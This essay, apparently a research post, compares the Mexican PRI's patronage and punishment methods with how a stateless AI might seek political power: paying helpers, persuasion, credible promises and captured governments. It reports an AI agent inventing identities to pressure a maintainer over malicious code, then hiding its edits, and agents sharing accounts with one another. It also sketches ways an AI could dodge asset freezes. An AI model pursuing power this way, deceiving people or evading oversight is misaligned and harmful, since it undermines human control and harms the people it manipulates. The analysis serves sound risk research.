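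Comparing federal spending in similar towns under Morena and opposition mayors would help settle whether Morena punishes disloyalty. Researchers made a comparison of this kind for the PRI's towns in 1997. Morena's record of responding to defeat is still short. It accepted the loss of more than half of Mexico City's boroughs in 2021, but the PRI also conceded many towns and several states before it had to give up the presidency.

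## Which of these methods needed a state, and which could an AI without one copy?

After 2000 the PRI survived without the federal budget because its governors still had their own budgets and police. An AI system seeking political power would start with neither. A "stateless AI" here means one that pursues its own aims with money, labour and information, but without a government's powers to tax, legislate, appoint or coerce. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. The AI agents described below, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing jobs that people had given them.

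Some people who study AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against people's wishes, expect an AI attempting this to look for human allies. The introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that a weak AI with its own aims might just obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a far stronger one might try to seize control. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports that safety activists have often warned that an AI could get round its lack of a body by paying people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even today's dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants.

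The PRI is most relevant to an AI of middling strength, because the party also depended on people it could not simply command.

### What each method required

The table shows what each of the PRI's methods needed. "Sole control" means people could not easily get the same thing from anyone else, and "sight" means the party could find out what people had done. Some entries are close calls.

| Method | Steady income | Sole control | Sight of conduct | Believable promise | Legal force |
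|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting an opposition town's funds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Land without full title | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nominations and public jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certifying union leaders | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Party registration and seats | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amnesty for opponents | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Newsprint on credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
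| Police and army | Yes | No | Some | No | Yes |
| Paying brokers and politicians | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paying reporters | Yes | No | Yes | Some | No |
| Funding rival groups | Yes | No | Some | Some | No |
| Gifts to voters | Yes | No | Little | Little | No |

The first eight methods needed the law, and in seven of them the law also gave the party sole control, as with the state's monopoly on imported newsprint and the certificates that union leaders needed. A private company can win that kind of control by beating its competitors, but it has to keep beating them, and a government can break the company up.

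A stateless AI might find weak substitutes for some of these methods. It could run a company and hire a politician's nephew, or buy farmland and rent it out on short leases. But it couldn't nominate anyone for governor, and it would need a court to evict a tenant.

The last four methods needed mainly money and information. In Oaxaca in 2004, Governor Murat reportedly helped pay for the publicity of a candidate who split the opposition vote. Anyone with enough money could have done that. An AI could make selective deals in the same way, for example by offering one opposition party money to stay out of an alliance.

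Controlling the state helped the PRI even when it was simply paying people. Many of its payments were illegal, but its own governments ran the police and the prosecutors, and it was fined over the oil union's money only after it had lost the presidency. People who took money from a stateless AI would risk arrest by police the AI did not control, and would probably want extra pay for the risk.

### What it costs to punish a town

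A state and an outsider differ most in their ability to use the PRI's main threat. The comparison below is an inference from Weingast's punishment game and the 1997 averages, not a published finding about AI.

In 1997, PRI towns received 37 pesos more per person than PAN towns, so a town of 50,000 people lost 1.85 million pesos a year, about 230,000 dollars, by switching to the PAN. Suppose an outsider with no public office wants to create the same gap.

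| | The town stays loyal | The town defects |
|---|---|---|
| PRI government | Pays 6.6 million pesos from taxes | Pays 4.75 million and keeps 1.85 million |
| Outsider | Pays 1.85 million of its own money | Pays nothing, and the town is back where it began |

In both cases, a voter compares her town's budget with one that is 37 pesos per person smaller. The government's cut probably matters more to her, because a town that falls below its usual budget may stop repairing its water pipes, while a town that loses a bonus may only go without a bandstand.

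If a hundred such towns all stay loyal, the government spends nothing beyond its usual grants, because it never has to carry out its threat. The outsider has to pay every loyal town its reward, which comes to 185 million pesos a year. The government could have spent its grants on something else, but any government has to return some of its taxes as services, so most of the money would have gone to towns anyway.

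An outsider might still be able to afford the bill. Mexico had roughly 95 million people in 1997, so 37 pesos per person comes to about 3.5 billion pesos a year, or well over 400 million dollars. A very large company could pay that, and an outsider would need to pay only in places where the money might change the result. The harder problem is that the government could tax the payments, ban them, or cancel their effect by cutting each town's grant by 37 pesos per person.

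A town that is paid for years also comes to see the money as normal. After ten years it may have hired teachers or borrowed against the payments, so stopping them would hurt like a budget cut. But by then the outsider would have spent 18.5 million pesos on this one town.

### When an outsider can take something away

An AI would not have to pay for loyalty if it already ran something the town needed. Say it manages the payroll, the water pumps and the tax records, and the pivotal voter would lose 40, in the units of the earlier punishment game, if it were replaced. An opposition mayor is worth only 30 to her, so if the AI can credibly threaten to withdraw when the opposition wins, she votes for the candidate it backs. The threat fails if a second supplier is ready to take over and she would lose only 10 by switching.

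Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments guard against coups by buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The same precaution would weaken this threat to town elections. The town's government could also order the supplier to keep the service running, or take it over. An AI could therefore rely on the threat only until the authorities noticed it and acted.

The other exception is an AI that acts through a captured government. Officials would keep their titles but follow the AI's instructions, so it could use every method in the table.

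Most work on this route concerns people who use AI to seize power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* argues that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. It recommends measures such as checking AI systems for secret loyalties. The team at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, guesses that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that an AI company's chief executive becomes a dictator this way, assuming that AI systems do not take over first.

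One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power instead, because he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use other people to control it.

Mexico's history suggests that governing through someone else is risky. Calles governed through three presidents, but the next one, Cárdenas, expelled him from Mexico. An official under an AI's influence could likewise use his legal powers against it, provided that soldiers and civil servants obeyed him and not the AI.

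### Could it earn the money?

The PRI controlled a government that collected taxes every year and, for much of the party's rule, sold oil. An AI without a state would have to earn money, steal it or persuade somebody to provide it.

AI models have done badly so far in public tests of earning money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small company gave seven leading models a computer and $300 each to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They had spent about $360 of the money they were given, and running them had cost the company about $2,800. Almost all of them were idle most of the time. One sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered, and the company voided the invoices.

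A longer test began in San Francisco in 2026, when the start-up Andon Labs put an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, in charge of a shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and premises that cost $7,500 a month. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg story, the shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed to take about $500 a day to break even. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast", suggests that the shop was still far from breaking even in September.

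A gift shop is hard to run profitably, and an agent might do better at a business that needs no premises. The developer of Automaton says the system must pay its running costs from its own cryptocurrency wallet, stops when the wallet is empty, and can use any profit to fund copies of itself. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes this design but gives no figures showing that it has made money.

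The PRI took most of its money from a state that already had an income. An AI that managed a company's accounts or a rich supporter's investments might be able to divert money in a similar way, without needing customers. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could do this.

### Could it find helpers and check on them?

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for jobs that need a body. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Hungarian artist who used it to pay somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Another listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason.

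The site's founder, however, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 displayed names. Nobody can verify the labels from the public data, and the requesters had cancelled more than half of the listings. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but this doesn't show how many people have done any work.

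Agents have hired people elsewhere. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed the supply was low. Another agent, Luna, posted job advertisements within five minutes of starting, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two employees, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. Some applicants reportedly did not know that they were talking to an AI. Luna can do a manager's work, but it still depends on people who can sign contracts. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company is the staff's legal employer.

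Checking on helpers from a distance seems easier. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent of listings asked for a photograph as proof of the work, 31 percent for proof of identity and 19 percent for repeated checks. Mexican brokers similarly lent voters phones to photograph their ballots. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those from human employers. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

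An employer that catches more idlers can offer lower pay, as in the earlier broker example. An AI that could cheaply examine thousands of photographs and messages might need to pay each helper less than the PRI did. It could also judge its brokers by each polling station's public results. But helpers can fake photographs, and AI tools make faking them easier.

An AI employer may also be easy to cheat. Before the shop, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's offices, and the staff there talked it into steep discounts.

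### Would anyone believe its promises?

A PRI politician who lost a nomination could wait for the next one because he expected the party to be in power six years later. A stateless AI could not offer that assurance. Suppose it promises an official a post worth 100 once it has gained power, and he sees a one-in-ten chance that it will both succeed and keep its word. The offer is worth 10 to him, so a modest bribe today would tempt him more.

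But if the AI pays someone in advance, he can take the money and do nothing. It would have to pay him in instalments as he delivered, and its income would have to last as long as it needed him.

For single tasks, a third party can solve this problem by holding the money. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains that RentAHuman keeps payments in escrow and releases them when the worker has finished, so the worker has to trust the website but not the AI. Escrow works well for a task like holding up a sign in Budapest, but less well for political favours, which are often illegal and take years to deliver. Some political rewards, such as a future governorship, can't be held in escrow at all.

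An AI may also fail to keep track of its own commitments. In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Better memory would fix that, but a developer could still retrain the model or replace it with one that would not keep the old model's commitments.

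A more capable AI's promises might be even less believable because, like the dictators in Magaloni's account, it would have no reason to reward allies it no longer needed. The PRI needed brokers and voters again at every election, so it had a reason to keep rewarding them. An AI's human helpers would have to consider whether it would still need them after it had won.

Other AI systems might have the same doubt. The online discussion *Why do they collude with each other* includes the point that an AI's promises to other AIs would be less credible if it were set on breaking the law and lying to humans. One participant expects AIs to try to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power, roughly as the generals who founded the PRI's first predecessor did in 1929.

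Humans could also make the offers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that people bargain with AI systems that may be secretly pursuing their own aims. Such deals might help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous systems built later. This is co-optation in reverse, and it has the same weakness. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that AI companies cannot come close to guaranteeing long-term promises to their models, because no company knows how much power it will have by then. A government could at least write its promise into law, which a stateless AI cannot do.

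### Persuasion instead of payment

An AI might not need to buy support if it could persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated their agreement again. AI systems shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

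The advantage seems to come from how much the AI could write. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, so an AI might persuade people just as well with false claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

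Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any visible effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that wanted votes would therefore have to talk to people shortly before the election, much as the PRI's brokers did. A text conversation costs far less than a bus or a bag of cement, but the AI's opponents could use AI too.

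The results are also weak evidence that an AI could recruit a particular official. One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, accepts that AI can nudge large groups but sees no evidence that it can persuade individuals to do distinct things. The charity experiment partly answers this objection, since giving is a distinct act. But its participants risked at most a pound, far less than a general who could go to prison for joining a coup.

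An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came closer to that kind of recruitment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that tried to put malicious code into a public software project in July 2026. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

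The agent was trying to finish a cybersecurity exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In 112 of the 122 runs that AISI reviewed, agents took no such actions against outsiders. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and faulty instructions in some runs made the exercise seem impossible by ordinary means. AISI also cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The attempt failed and had no political aim, but it shows that an AI can create false supporters and try to use them on a particular person without human direction.

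An agent may also find allies among other AI agents. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

### Would it need allies at all?

If an AI became far more capable than people, it might not need bargains like the PRI's. *AI can win a conflict against us* compares humans with chimpanzees, who could not defeat us even if they all joined forces. *AI-enabled coups* discusses systems that are better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. If such systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need the people who can now stop him by refusing to cooperate. The losses of Luna, the AI that runs a gift shop, are weak evidence against this argument because it is about much stronger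 systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and other systems step by step, through ordinary incentives, even if no AI were hostile or sought power. The PRI wanted something from nearly everyone, if only a vote, which gave even a poor farmer a little bargaining power. On this view, the danger is that institutions will stop needing anything from people, and so will have no reason to buy a broker or threaten a town.

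*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed in accounts of this kind, noting that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. If progress stalled, or people responded to early losses by changing the rules, the process might stop. Mexico's voters did eventually respond, but it took them decades.

The comparison with the PRI is also suspect because the generals who created the party already ran the government and the army. Its history therefore shows much more about how a group can keep a state than about how an outsider can acquire one. A stateless AI would start in a position more like that of the PAN, which needed 61 years to win the presidency, or of the department stores that stopped advertising in *Excélsior* but gave up after about six months.

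An AI might get further than either because it could run many copies of itself and work without rest, but it would still have no right to appoint a governor.

### Would the things that weakened the PRI weaken an AI?

Towns with income from trade or migrants were among the first to leave the PRI, because they had less to lose. A second supplier of services, or a law against cutting them off for political reasons, would protect a town from an AI in much the same way. Higher incomes would also help against bribery, since better-off officials and voters usually cost more to bribe.

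Greene thinks the PRI lost power largely because privatisation took away its money. An AI might lose its money much faster because banks can freeze accounts, and data centre owners can also switch off its computers. The PRI was safer from this because it controlled the institutions that could have cut it off for most of its rule. However, investigators would first have to find the AI's accounts, which it could spread across many countries and hold in other people's names.

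Economic crises may threaten an AI less than they threatened the PRI. The collapse of the peso hurt the PRI partly because voters blamed the government. They would be less likely to blame an organisation that held no office, or that they had never heard of. An AI with income from several countries could also keep paying its Mexican helpers through a recession in Mexico.

The PRI's worst scare came in 1988, when the party split. Ambitious ministers had competed for the same office, which copies of a single AI would not necessarily do. Systems from different companies might have conflicting aims, and nobody knows whether they would divide or cooperate. An AI's human helpers could certainly fall out, as the brokers in Cuajimalpa did in 2012.

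The PRI kept its politicians partly because nobody could remember it losing. An AI without a state would start with no such record, so its helpers would have reason to leave as soon as they thought it might fail. They might also try to be the first to go to the police, because prosecutors often go easier on the first member of a conspiracy to confess.
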